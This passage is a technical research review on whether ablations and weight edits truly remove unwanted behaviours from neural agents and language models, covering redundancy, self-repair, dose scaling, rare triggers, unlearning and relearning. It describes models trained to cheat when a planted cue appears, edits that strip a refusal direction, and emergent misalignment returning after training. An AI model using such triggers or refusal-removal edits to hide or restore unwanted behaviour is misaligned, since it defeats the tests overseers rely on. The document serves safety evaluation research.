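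More backups make the problem worse. If k channels can each produce the behaviour alone, each has a Shapley value of 1/k, so ten such channels would score only 0.1 each and might look unimportant. With three such channels, ablating any two would have no effect, because the third would still produce the behaviour.

To test any number of suspected backup channels, the researcher ablates them all together, checks that the behaviour has gone, and then restores each one while the others stay ablated. If each channel brings the behaviour back by itself, they are backups for one another. For k channels this takes only k + 1 ablations, but it depends on suspecting the right ones. If the behaviour survives when all of them are ablated, at least one backup is not among the suspected channels.

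### Combined ablations in a game-playing network

*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) compares single with combined ablations in a network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. The network has 19 neurons, including 12 inputs that receive a compressed version of two video frames and one output for each of six actions. An evolutionary algorithm produced it by varying the connections and keeping the networks that played best. It played weakly, averaging 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a person.

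When Fakhar and Hilgetag silenced the neurons one at a time, two of the inputs mattered most and neuron 0 hardly mattered. When they cut single connections instead, the most damaging cut was to neuron 0's connection to itself. Silencing neuron 0 had removed that same connection, along with ten others, with little effect.

Neuron 0 is the output for "no action". Input −4 excites it, and the neuron's connection to itself inhibits it. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 eventually overpowers the other outputs and the agent stops playing. Cutting the connection from input −4 as well removes the excitation, and the agent plays normally again. Neuroscientists call this recovery of function after a second lesion a Sprague effect. The network's weights were fixed throughout, so the recovery involved no learning.

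If shooting aliens had been the unwanted behaviour, a researcher who cut the self-connection would have seen the shooting stop. But the agent would still have had everything it needed to shoot, and one further cut would have restored the behaviour. Testing the agent's other abilities would have given a warning, because the agent froze after the first cut. In a larger agent, two opposing units might control only one behaviour, and such a test might then give no warning.

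This pair of connections also shows why a study should report all four results for a pair and not only the interaction score. If 1 is normal play and 0 is a frozen agent, the score is 1 − 0 − 1 + 1 = 1, the same as for the mouse that needs both channels. But the mouse loses the behaviour when either channel is ablated, while the agent freezes only when one particular connection is ablated and the other is left intact.

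Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated Shapley values by sampling 1,000 orderings. Neuron 0 now ranked first. The connection from input −4 to neuron 0 had a large negative value, although cutting it alone had no effect. They also measured how much each single ablation changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. These changes agreed with the single-ablation ranking rather than the Shapley values, so this second internal measure would have made a researcher more confident in a misleading result.

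The Shapley ranking also needs careful interpretation, because it mostly describes heavily damaged networks. When a unit is restored in a random ordering, an average of half the other units are still missing. Removing neuron 0 from the intact network had almost no effect, so its high Shapley value must come largely from networks that other ablations had already damaged. Shapley values are useful for finding interactions, but they don't predict what a small edit to a working agent will do.

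Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, extended the method to much larger networks and to outputs with many parts, such as the pixels of an image. For a policy network, this would mean calculating a separate value for each unit's effect on each action. Their largest case was Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 "experts", subnetworks of which only a few process any given piece of text. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems by only 14%, about the same as removing a single important one. Dixit and colleagues suggest that some of the 70 are redundant, or that the network redistributes their work. But the result would be the same if those experts did nothing for these problems. Dixit and colleagues also point out that the values of individual units can't show that two units overlap in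 function.

The amount of redundancy also depends on training. In networks of 200 neurons that classified handwritten digits, Dixit and colleagues removed the 40 neurons with the highest Shapley values. Accuracy fell to chance if training had penalized large weights, but only to 50% if it had not.

### The cost of searching for backups

The maze agent's cheese-tracking layer has 128 channels, which form 8,128 pairs, 341,376 triples and more than ten million sets of four. At 200 episodes per ablation, testing every pair would take 1.6 million episodes, which is feasible in a fast gridworld. Testing every triple would take 68 million episodes.

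Sampling orderings makes Shapley values practical to estimate. For Mixtral, 1,000 of the possible orderings took just under nine days on one GPU. For 128 channels, 1,000 orderings require about 128,000 ablated networks, and running one episode with each may be enough, because the randomness averages out across episodes. In the mouse with two interchangeable channels, sampling 1,000 orderings would estimate each value of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.016. But even precise values would not show that the two channels back each other up. Randomly sampling pairs is a poor way to find such backups, because if only one of the 8,128 pairs is redundant, a sample of 1,000 has a 12% chance of including it.

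Group ablation is more efficient. A researcher could divide the 128 channels into 16 groups of eight and ablate every group and every pair of groups, which takes 136 ablations. If two channels in different groups back each other up, the behaviour will disappear only when both groups are ablated, and another 64 ablations will identify the channels. This search would miss three interchangeable channels in three different groups, and finding them would require testing all 560 triples of groups.

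Removing 16 channels at once may also leave the mouse unable to navigate, so it is even more important here to use the usual controls of ablating random groups of the same size and testing other abilities. A group can also contain two units that oppose each other, like the two connections in the Space Invaders network. Ablating that group may change nothing, even though one of them has a large effect.

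A researcher can also ablate the main candidate and then test every remaining channel with the candidate still disabled. This takes 127 further ablations and will find a single backup, but it fails if there are two, since removing either leaves the other. For a short list, a researcher can test every combination of channels. The 11 cheese-tracking channels have only 2,048. That would show how those channels work together, but it would not detect a backup outside the list.

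### Compensation in language models

In a redundant network, the backup may behave exactly the same before and after the ablation. In compensation, the remaining units change what they contribute. Most of the evidence for compensation comes from language models.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed 1,209 factual statements. The model gives every possible next word or word fragment a score, called a logit, and the layers' outputs add up to produce these scores. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. Its total effect is the change in that score when a researcher ablates the layer and lets every later layer respond.

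For most layers and statements, McGrath and colleagues found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation might also disrupt later layers. After they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more. Some late MLP layers, which normally reduce the score of the preferred answer, reduced it less. In the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

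An earlier study found similar backups in GPT-2 Small and suggested that they came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables units. The model that McGrath and colleagues studied was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. They speculate that training sometimes breaks parts of a network by accident, which would favour networks that still work when parts fail, but they did not test this.

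Two simple circuits illustrate why an ablation may have little effect. In one, a later unit always cancels the first unit's output, so the total is zero with or without the first unit. In the other, a later unit outputs nothing until the first unit fails, then supplies the missing output. Ablating the first unit doesn't change the total output of either circuit, but only the second circuit has a backup.

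In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual attention heads in several models, using ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the correct answer's score and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

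Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later layers, but it was partial and varied greatly from one word to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the ablation improved the prediction. Part of the self-repair came from rescaling rather than from other units taking over. Before these models calculate their scores, they divide the sum of all the layers' outputs by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the sum smaller, so the division magnifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate, as a rough guide, that this restores about 30% of a head's direct effect. Zero ablation can change the size of the sum especially strongly, so they recommend avoiding it or holding the divisor fixed.

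Another part of self-repair came from neurons that normally cancel some of the head's effect. Suppose a head adds x to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the head also removes that subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. The neurons that did this varied from one text to another. For the head that Rushing and Nanda examined most closely, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors to self-repair on more than 16% of the words they selected. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

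### Ablation as a dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues instead that the opposition Rushing and Nanda observed is the general explanation, and that researchers have mistaken it for a reaction because an ablation tests only one point on a continuous scale.

Their scale starts from two matched inputs, x and x′, that call for opposite responses. If a unit's activations on them are a and a′, then the midpoint is m = (a + a′)/2 and the contrast is Δ = a′ − a. Fixing the unit's activation at a value v gives it a dose of

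λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the unit at its value on x, a dose of 0 removes the difference between the two inputs, and a dose of −1 gives the unit its value on x′.

Suppose a channel's activation is 4 when the dish is on the left of a junction and 0 when it is on the right. For a maze with the dish on the left, m = 2 and Δ = −4. The doses are as follows.

| Channel fixed at | Dose λ | Effect in a maze with the dish on the left |
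|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | The signal is unchanged. |
| 3 | 0.5 | Half the signal remains, measured from the midpoint. |
| 2 | 0 | The channel no longer favours either side. |
| 0 | −1 | The channel signals a dish on the right. |

Fixing the channel at 3 halves the signal, even though it moves the activation only a quarter of the way from 4 to 0. Zero ablation is supposed to delete the signal, but it inverts it. The mouse may then turn right, away from the dish, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it has lost interest in dishes. In mazes with the dish on the right, the same ablation changes nothing because the channel's activation was already 0.

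Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 only if the reference mazes are balanced. If three quarters of them have the dish on the left, the mean is 3, so half the signal remains in those mazes, and in the others the channel sends a half-strength signal for the wrong side. Resampling can leave the signal intact or invert it, depending on which maze supplies the replacement. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation gave some pairs of inputs doses with absolute values as large as 5.1, far outside the natural range.

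Ahmad and colleagues tested what later units do as the dose changes. They asked four language models from different developers whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the model's preference for the right answer. The researchers gave these core neurons various doses and measured how much each later unit contributed to the right answer. Within the natural range, from λ = −1 to λ = 1, the contribution of unit r approximately followed a straight line:

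E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ.

Here own_r is the unit's contribution when the core's signal is absent, and γ_r is a fixed slope. Units with a negative slope are counterweights, which oppose the core's signal, and units with a positive slope are relays, which pass it on. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained between 65% and 91% of the variation at the two intermediate doses, depending on the model. In GPT-2 Small, on a task of choosing the right name to complete a sentence, seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

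For example, the line for one neuron in Mistral has an intercept of about −0.40 and a slope of about −0.40 on true statements. The neuron therefore lowers the score for the right answer by 0.80 in the intact model, by 0.40 when the core's signal is removed, and by almost nothing when the signal is inverted. It follows the same rule in all three cases, and it was already lowering the score before the ablation. But researchers running an ablation study would see its contribution rise and report that it had compensated.

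Two other facts support this. Ahmad and colleagues chose their candidates from the models' weights alone, before running any ablation. Also, the more closely a later unit's input weights matched the core's output, the steeper its slope tended to be, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The weights predict the size of the slope but not whether the unit is a counterweight or a relay.

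The evidence for an exactly straight line is weaker. The intermediate doses lie between those used to fit the lines, so any smooth curve might have predicted them, and a slightly curved line predicted them better than a straight one. The law doesn't hold outside the natural range. Ahmad and colleagues selected units connected with words for truth and falsehood, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold elsewhere. Most importantly, they don't rule out true backups, which contribute almost nothing until another unit fails. They have a good case that standing counterweights explain much of the self-repair in these tasks, but not that counterweights explain all self-repair.

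The two explanations have very different consequences for a removal claim. Suppose unit A adds 1.0 to a mouse's preference for the dish and a counterweight subtracts 0.7, leaving a preference of 0.3. Removing A's signal reduces the preference to 0. In another mouse, A adds 1.0 and a backup stays silent until A fails, when it adds 0.7. Removing A reduces this mouse's preference from 1.0 to 0.7. The drop is 0.3 and the self-repair is 0.7 in both mice, but the first mouse loses its preference entirely and the second keeps most of it. A study therefore has to report how much of the behaviour remains as well as how much it changed. It should also check which units it is removing, because ablating the counterweight in the first mouse would raise the preference from 0.3 to 1.0.

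### Redundancy and recovery in agents

The evidence from reinforcement learning is much thinner. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) trained agents to move two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Jaco, to a target. Some agents trained with randomly changing colours and textures to prepare them for the real world. The researchers then zeroed each channel of the two convolutional layers in turn. The Fetch agents were barely affected, while the effects on the Jaco agents varied. In one Jaco agent, removing a single channel lowered the success rate from 81% to 72%. Some ablations improved the performance of agents that were already performing below their best.

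Dai and colleagues expected the random colours and textures to make the agents' representations more redundant, so that single ablations would have less varied effects. The results did not support this. But single ablations are a weak test of the idea, because a channel can be harmless to remove either because it has a backup or because it does nothing. Dai and colleagues mention ablating pairs or larger groups to check for redundancy, and note that the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test, but they report only single ablations.

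These experiments show that some agents tolerate the loss of individual units, but not that the remaining units compensate. To show compensation, a researcher has to measure what those units contribute before and after the ablation. Bloom did this for his small decision transformer. When he ablated either attention head, the MLP's contribution against stepping forward also weakened, which is the opposite of compensation. In Ahmad and colleagues' terms, the MLP acted more like a relay than a counterweight.

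Findings from language models may not carry over to these agents. For example, a policy network without normalization layers can't compensate by rescaling its outputs. But researchers can still run the dose experiment on an agent. A simulator can easily produce two mazes that differ only in which side the dish is on, and the difference between the scores for "left" and "right" can replace the difference between "true" and "false".

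Unlike a model answering a single question, an agent can also recover from an ablation by correcting its earlier actions. Suppose an ablation reduces a mouse's chance of turning the right way at a junction from 0.9 to 0.6. If the mouse comes back after every wrong turn and has time for four attempts, its chance of success falls only from 99.99% to 97.4%, so the success rate reflects little of the ablation's effect on each decision. Dai and colleagues counted a trial as successful if the arm reached the target within 20 steps, so after an ablation the arm could start in the wrong direction, respond to later camera images and still succeed.

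By the same arithmetic, a test that records only the first decision can make an edit look more effective than it is. Subtracting the cheese vector reduced the maze agent's median probability of turning towards the cheese to 0.03. If an edited mouse had that probability of turning towards a dish each of the 20 times it passed a junction, it would take the turn at least once in 46% of episodes.

To separate recovery within the network from recovery through later actions, a researcher can record the observations from an intact agent's episode and feed them to the ablated network. The ablated agent's choices then have no influence on what it observes, so any behaviour that remains must come from the network itself. Running the ablated agent freely shows how much its later actions add. A safety claim has to rest on the free runs, because they show whether the agent can still reach its goal, even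 if it takes longer.

### Tests to report before claiming removal

The tests below assume that the researcher has stated in advance which behaviour the edit should remove, in which range of mazes, and how much of it may remain.

| Test | Procedure | Result that counts against the removal claim |
|---|---|---|
| Joint ablation | Ablate all the candidate units together, and compare with many random sets of the same size. | The behaviour survives, or random sets suppress it just as well. |
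| Restoration | With all the candidates ablated, restore one at a time. | A unit that the final edit leaves intact brings the behaviour back. |
| Further ablation | Keep the edit in place and ablate the remaining units, first singly and then in groups. | The behaviour returns, or what is left of it falls further, which reveals another unit that supports it. |
| Dose | Fix the edited units at several values within their natural range, and report λ for each. | The behaviour disappears only at doses that invert the signal. |
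| Response of other units | Record what the later units contribute before and after the edit. Then repeat the ablation while holding suspected backups at the values they had in the intact agent. | The behaviour is weaker with the backups held than with them free to respond. |
| Full episodes | Run the edited agent freely, with enough time to correct its mistakes, and record first decisions, path lengths and final outcomes. | The agent still reaches the unwanted goal, even if it takes longer. |

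If a network has no connections that skip layers, holding an entire later layer at its values from before the ablation would block every effect of the ablation. The researcher therefore has to hold suspected backups individually.

After some of these results, a researcher may still be able to support a removal claim by changing the edit. For instance, if restoring one channel brings the behaviour back, the researcher has to add that channel to the edit and rerun the tests from the start. The final round should use mazes that played no part in choosing the units, because repeated searching may produce an edit that works only in the mazes used to find it.

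The study should also say which combinations it covered. Finding that no pair of the 128 channels restores the behaviour is a much stronger result than finding the same for 1,000 sampled pairs, but neither result rules out a backup that needs three channels. The researcher should repeat the tests on several agents trained from different random starting weights. Dai and colleagues trained five agents for each setting but ablated only the best one, so their results can't show whether the other four would have tolerated the same ablations.

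## Testing whether a disposition is gone

If an edited mouse passes the tests for redundancy and no longer visits the dish in any test maze, this supports a removal claim for mazes like those tested. An absence claim is harder to support, because the mouse could have passed for reasons other than losing the disposition.

| Why the mouse may have passed | Test that can expose this |
|---|---|
| The edit works only in mazes like the ones used to choose it. | Try new layouts, objects and starting points. |
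| The mouse still seeks dishes, but only when some cue is present. | Try deliberately to elicit the behaviour. |
| The edit damaged the mouse's ability to reach anything. | Measure its other abilities. |
| The weights still contain most of what dish-seeking needs, and the edit only blocks its use. | Retrain the mouse and see how fast the behaviour returns. |

### How much a clean run proves

If an agent fails in a share p of levels, the probability that it gets through n independent levels without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

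p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If an agent completes 10,000 levels without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.03% with 95% confidence, because any higher rate would produce such a run less than one time in 20. An agent with a 0.03% failure rate would still fail about 300 times in a million levels. One failure in the 10,000 would raise the upper bound to about 0.047%.

The levels have to be independent. Playing 100 levels 100 times each gives 10,000 episodes, but if the level determines whether the agent fails, they count as only 100 trials and the bound is 3%.

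Choosing among edits also weakens the bound. An edit with a true failure rate of 1.2% has a 5% chance of showing no failures in 256 mazes. A researcher who tries 20 such edits has a 64% chance of seeing at least one with no failures, so the final round of tests needs fresh mazes.

The bound also applies to only one trained agent. If an editing procedure succeeds on five agents out of five, its failure rate across agents trained that way could still be as high as 45% by the same formula.

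### Triggers that the tests never contain

A clean run says nothing about levels that the test generator can't produce. Suppose the agent misbehaves only when a trigger is present. Let q be the share of test levels that contain the trigger, and r the probability that the agent misbehaves when it sees it. The overall failure rate is qr, so a clean run shows only that

r ≤ 3/(nq).

If the agent completes 10,000 levels without misbehaving and the trigger appears in one level in ten, r is at most 0.3%. If the trigger appears in one level in 1,000, r could be as high as 30%. At one in 10,000, the formula gives 300%, which sets no limit, and there is a 37% chance that the trigger never appeared. If q is zero, the agent could misbehave every time it meets the trigger, however many levels it has passed.

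A trigger can easily be so rare that random testing will probably miss it. Suppose each square of a maze is a wall with probability one half, and the trigger is a particular arrangement of walls across 20 given squares. It occurs in about one maze in a million, so 10,000 random mazes have only about a 1% chance of including it.

The bound can be extended to a new setting: if no level is more than k times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most k × 3/n. If a level can occur in use but not in testing, no finite k exists, and this method gives no bound.

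*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to cheat on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as a remark that a senior researcher had given that answer. When a cue was added to questions that the trained GPT-OSS-20B had answered correctly without one, the model switched to the wrong option 70.3% of the time. Without cues, its accuracy was 45.5%, compared with 57.5% before this training. A tester who never used a cue might have noticed the lower accuracy but would have had no reason to suspect cheating.

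GPT-OSS-20B also switched 26.1% of the time before He and colleagues trained it to cheat. An edit that perfectly undid their training would have returned the model to that rate, so researchers should state whether they aim to restore the original rate or to reach zero.

The statistics are easy once a tester knows the trigger, but thinking of the trigger is hard. If all 10,000 levels contain the trigger, q equals 1, and a clean run gives r an upper bound of 0.03%.

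### New environments and attempts to elicit the behaviour

The most useful new environments change whatever stayed constant while the researcher chose the edit. For the mouse, this could be the dish's colour, the size of the maze or the number of dishes. If the mouse still ignores dishes, the edit probably doesn't depend on something specific to the original mazes. The maze agent's cheese vector would have failed such a test because it worked only for cheese near the original position.

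Elicitation goes further by searching for conditions that bring the behaviour back. In a simulator, a researcher can have a program alter mazes step by step to raise the probability that the mouse turns towards the dish. One success refutes the claim that the disposition is gone. A failed search makes it less likely that triggers of the kind it covered exist, but it can't be used to estimate how often the behaviour would occur, because the program didn't draw its mazes at random.

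In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested two methods of unlearning, which trains a language model to lose particular knowledge. Simply rephrasing a question, or placing five worked examples before it, could raise accuracy on the supposedly lost material more than tenfold.

A tester can also start the agent partway through the unwanted behaviour, for example by placing the mouse a few steps down the path to the dish. An edit that only changes the first turn would fail this test. He et al. applied the same idea to training by cutting off the cheating model's answers at random points and rewarding it for recovering from there. In GPT-OSS-20B, this reduced the rate of switching to the planted answer to 2.0%, compared with 5.9% after ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers.

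### Other abilities

An agent that can't do anything will also pass a test for unwanted behaviour. He et al. found a clear case of this in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. They used gradient ascent to make the model's cheating answers less likely, and the rate of switching fell from 71.9% to 0.6%, the lowest of any method they tried. But the model then answered only 0.7% of questions with a cue correctly, so it had stopped choosing the planted option without going back to solving the problem.

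On questions without a cue, the same model still scored 39.5%, down from 46.8% before the edit. Testing its abilities only on these questions would have missed most of the damage. The equivalent test for the mouse is whether it can reach the cheese in mazes that also contain a dish.

These comparisons need large samples too. If the original mouse reaches the cheese in 95% of mazes and the edited one appears to do equally well, testing each on 256 mazes leaves an uncertainty of nearly four percentage points either way in the difference between them. With 10,000 mazes each, the uncertainty falls to 0.6 points. Finding no significant drop in a small test is therefore weak evidence that an ability is intact.

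### Lesions of a microprocessor

The number of different behaviours tested matters as much as the number of episodes. Jonas and Kording demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), using a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated the chip, from an early Atari games console, transistor by transistor and treated three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours. They then disabled each of the 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each game would still start.

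Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each affected some games but not others. The transistors implement simple operations such as addition, which any program might use, so a researcher who concluded that some were "Donkey Kong transistors" would be wrong. Jonas and Kording call such a finding "grossly misleading" and doubt that it would generalize to other games.

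A transistor that many games need can look specific to one game if a researcher tests only a few. Suppose a third of all possible games need a certain transistor. If a researcher tests three games at random, there is a 44% chance that exactly one needs it, which would make the transistor look specific to that game. With 20 games, the chance falls to 0.3%.

The "no effect" result has the same weakness. Jonas and Kording tested only whether the games started, so a transistor that matters later in a game could look useless. Likewise, an edit that spares the two or three abilities a researcher tests may still destroy others.

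The analogy is limited because engineers designed the chip to run any program, whereas training may give an agent units that specialize in one kind of object, as the buzzsaw direction in CoinRun seems to. But showing that a unit is specialized requires testing many behaviours, preferably including some that share parts of the task. For a dish-seeking unit, those might include avoiding dishes, pushing them and walking around them.

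### Retraining

Behavioural tests can't distinguish an agent that has lost a disposition from one that has stopped showing it but whose weights still contain nearly everything the disposition needs. Retraining can help, because the second agent should recover the behaviour sooner.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) ran the experiment closest to an ablation in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They removed the neurons that mattered most for recognizing named entities, such as people and places, and performance collapsed. After retraining for two passes through the training data, one model, DistilBERT, recovered to within 0.022 of its original average F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1. The removed concepts had moved to other neurons in earlier layers. Unlike compensation within a forward pass, this recovery required changes to the weights. Because the retraining used the same task,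 some of the recovery may have been new learning.

Further training can also restore a behaviour without undoing the edit. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five language models to remove or weaken a direction associated with refusing harmful requests, using the same kind of projection as in the CoinRun edit. The average refusal rate fell from 90% to 6%. It rose to 61% after they fine-tuned the models on general-purpose examples, of which only about 0.1% were refusals.

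To see whether training had reversed the edit, they calculated

ρ = (‖dᵀW_tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖),

where d is the removed direction and W is a matrix of weights before the edit, after it, or after fine-tuning. A value of 1 would mean that the weights write as strongly along d as they originally did. The average was 0.004. The models had lost 69% of the edit's effect on behaviour, but training had restored only 0.4% of what the edit removed from the weights. A team that monitored only the edited weights would have concluded that the edit was still working.

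In another experiment, Glass and colleagues trained the edited models by reinforcement learning with a reward model, and the edit lost only 2% of its effect. They caution against attributing the small loss to the training method, because the data and settings also differed between experiments. An edited agent should be retested after any further training.

Keeping the located features suppressed during training may not be enough either. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalizes changes to internal features linked to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on narrow data such as insecure code makes it misbehave much more widely. The method worked well for one pass through the data, but with continued training the misalignment eventually returned despite the penalty.

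### Recovery or new learning

If an edited mouse seeks dishes again after retraining, it may have recovered an old disposition or learned a new one. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way to separate these explanations for facts. They made a language model unlearn a set of independent facts, such as the years of historical events, then retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Learning when one event happened doesn't reveal when another did, so correct answers about the held-out facts must come from information still in the weights. They measured

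recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining),

using only the held-out facts. For knowledge from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods they tried, provided the method had not badly damaged other knowledge. The methods had hidden most of the information without removing it.

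The results were different for invented birthdays that the researchers had taught the model shortly beforehand. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. As a control, the researchers retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, and its accuracy on the held-out ones never exceeded 31.2%. Knowledge added late in training may therefore be easier to remove. In research on agents, an edit may look more effective than it is if researchers added the disposition at the end of training in order to test removing it.

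A low recovery rate still doesn't prove that the information is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. The design also doesn't work for general abilities. A mouse that learns to seek dishes in some mazes will seek them in others, so holding out half of the mazes can't distinguish recovery from new learning.

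For a disposition, the researcher has to compare learning speeds instead. If the edited mouse needs 2,000 training steps to seek dishes again, and a similar control mouse that never sought them needs 20,000, the edited mouse's weights must have kept something that helps it relearn the behavior. The control should receive the same edit, since the edit may change how fast a network learns.

Earlier exposure can make relearning much faster. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this effect rehearsal priming and reports that it grows with the length of the original exposure. Models that had shown emergent misalignment and then received corrective training became misaligned again within a few steps of harmful fine-tuning.

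Slow relearning is harder to interpret. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a network learned an artificial grammar, then trained on a version with some rules deleted, then trained on the full grammar again. Relearning took longer when the middle stage had lasted longer. For the lowest level of the grammar, it took longer than learning from random weights, because the network first had to undo its suppression of the deleted rules. A mouse that relearns slowly may therefore have lost its disposition or acquired a strong habit that opposes it.

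A researcher should also vary the retraining settings before concluding that a behaviour is hard to restore. Deeb and Roger tested a model that other researchers had trained to resist harmful fine-tuning. By trying many learning rates and training lengths, they fine-tuned it to an accuracy as high as the original model reached after fine-tuning.

### Does localization show where to edit?

If an edit blocks a behaviour's output but leaves its source intact, retraining can reconnect the two by another route. One possible remedy is to edit where the network stores the relevant information. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether that is the best place to edit, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, could recall correctly.

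They located each fact by causal tracing. This method adds random noise to the model's representation of a subject, such as the Space Needle, so that it no longer gives the right city. The researchers then copy activations from a few layers of an undisturbed run into the disturbed run and measure how much of the answer returns:

tracing effect = (p_restored − p_noised) / (p_original − p_noised),

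where p is the probability of the right answer. In one example, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 originally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.5, their tracing effect would be 0.54.

Next, they edited each fact with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one layer to make the model give a chosen false answer. They measured success by

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

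where p is now the probability of the false answer. If the assumption were right, a fact would be easier to overwrite in a layer where it had a large tracing effect. At layer 6, where researchers usually apply ROME to this model, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

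This result is partly due to how well ROME works. The average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for the tracing effect to explain. The choice of layer probably explains so much mainly because edits to the last layer do badly.

However, the finding held up in many variations. Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success, a second model and another set of facts. They also tried locating facts by zero ablation, and again found no useful relationship. They then tried other editing tasks: replacing the answer with the one the model gave under noise, erasing the right answer, strengthening it, and making the model give it despite the noise. Across four editing methods and all of these tasks, including erasure, which is the most like removing a disposition, the tracing effect explained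 at most another 3.2% of the variance.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so. An edit elsewhere can override what those layers contribute, so the place where a network carries information may not be the best place to change its behaviour. Hase and colleagues tested only short factual sentences, and the result may differ for other kinds of behaviour.

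### Later evidence on localization

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether a successful edit shows that the researcher found the right place. Earlier work had made a language model more truthful by adding a vector to 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, chosen with probes. Wang and Veitch first repeated this with the usual vectors, and the chosen heads worked far better than random ones. They then used training to find the best edit for each set of heads. With these edits, random sets often did as well as the chosen set, and both nearly matched fine-tuning that was not restricted to particular heads. When they tried 24 heads one at a time, five were each as effective alone as a whole set.

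This criticism applies less to ablation, because an ablation can only overwrite what a unit was contributing, while a trained edit can write new behaviour into almost any part of a network. The criticism applies fully to studies that locate units and then fine-tune only those. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes controlled experiments in which such training worked as well in randomly chosen regions as in the located ones.

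In most of these studies, nobody knows where the information is stored. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, solved this problem by choosing the location in advance. They taught language models the personal details of groups of invented people, and training on each group could change only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. They then applied three existing unlearning methods and scored how well each method's changes picked out the right weights. The methods scored between 0.50 and 0.52, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

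A simple method given the correct weights scored about 0.91. It removed the details well with little damage to other knowledge, and the resulting model leaked the fewest email addresses after further training on other people's details. However, the best existing method limited leaks of phone and driver's licence numbers equally well, despite its near-chance score. Accurate localization seems to help, but durable removal doesn't always require it. The experiment also depended on artificially confining the information, whereas ordinary training may spread it more widely.

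In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that the method of localization matters. Causal tracing ranks components by their effect on the output, so it tends to favour those that turn stored information into an answer. Guo and colleagues instead looked for the layers that first retrieve the information. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained probes on every layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. They then fine-tuned only those layers so that the model would name a different sport.

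The edits to the retrieval layers carried over better to multiple-choice questions, where the models gave the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than after the alternative edits. To test durability, the researchers retrained the models on the original answers for half of the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. The retraining recovered up to 63% of the lost information after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the retrieval layers. Probes could also still read the original sport almost fully from early layers after the edits guided by causal tracing.

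This is the best evidence here that understanding a mechanism can make an edit more durable, but the retraining comparison was informative for only one of the tasks. In the others, the models relearned the facts too easily or not at all, whichever layers the researchers had edited.

An ablation study of the mouse could mislead in the same way as causal tracing. Ranking units by how much their removal reduces visits to the dish may favour late units that turn a preference into a movement. If those units are removed but an earlier layer still computes the way to the dish, retraining only has to reconnect that computation to movement.

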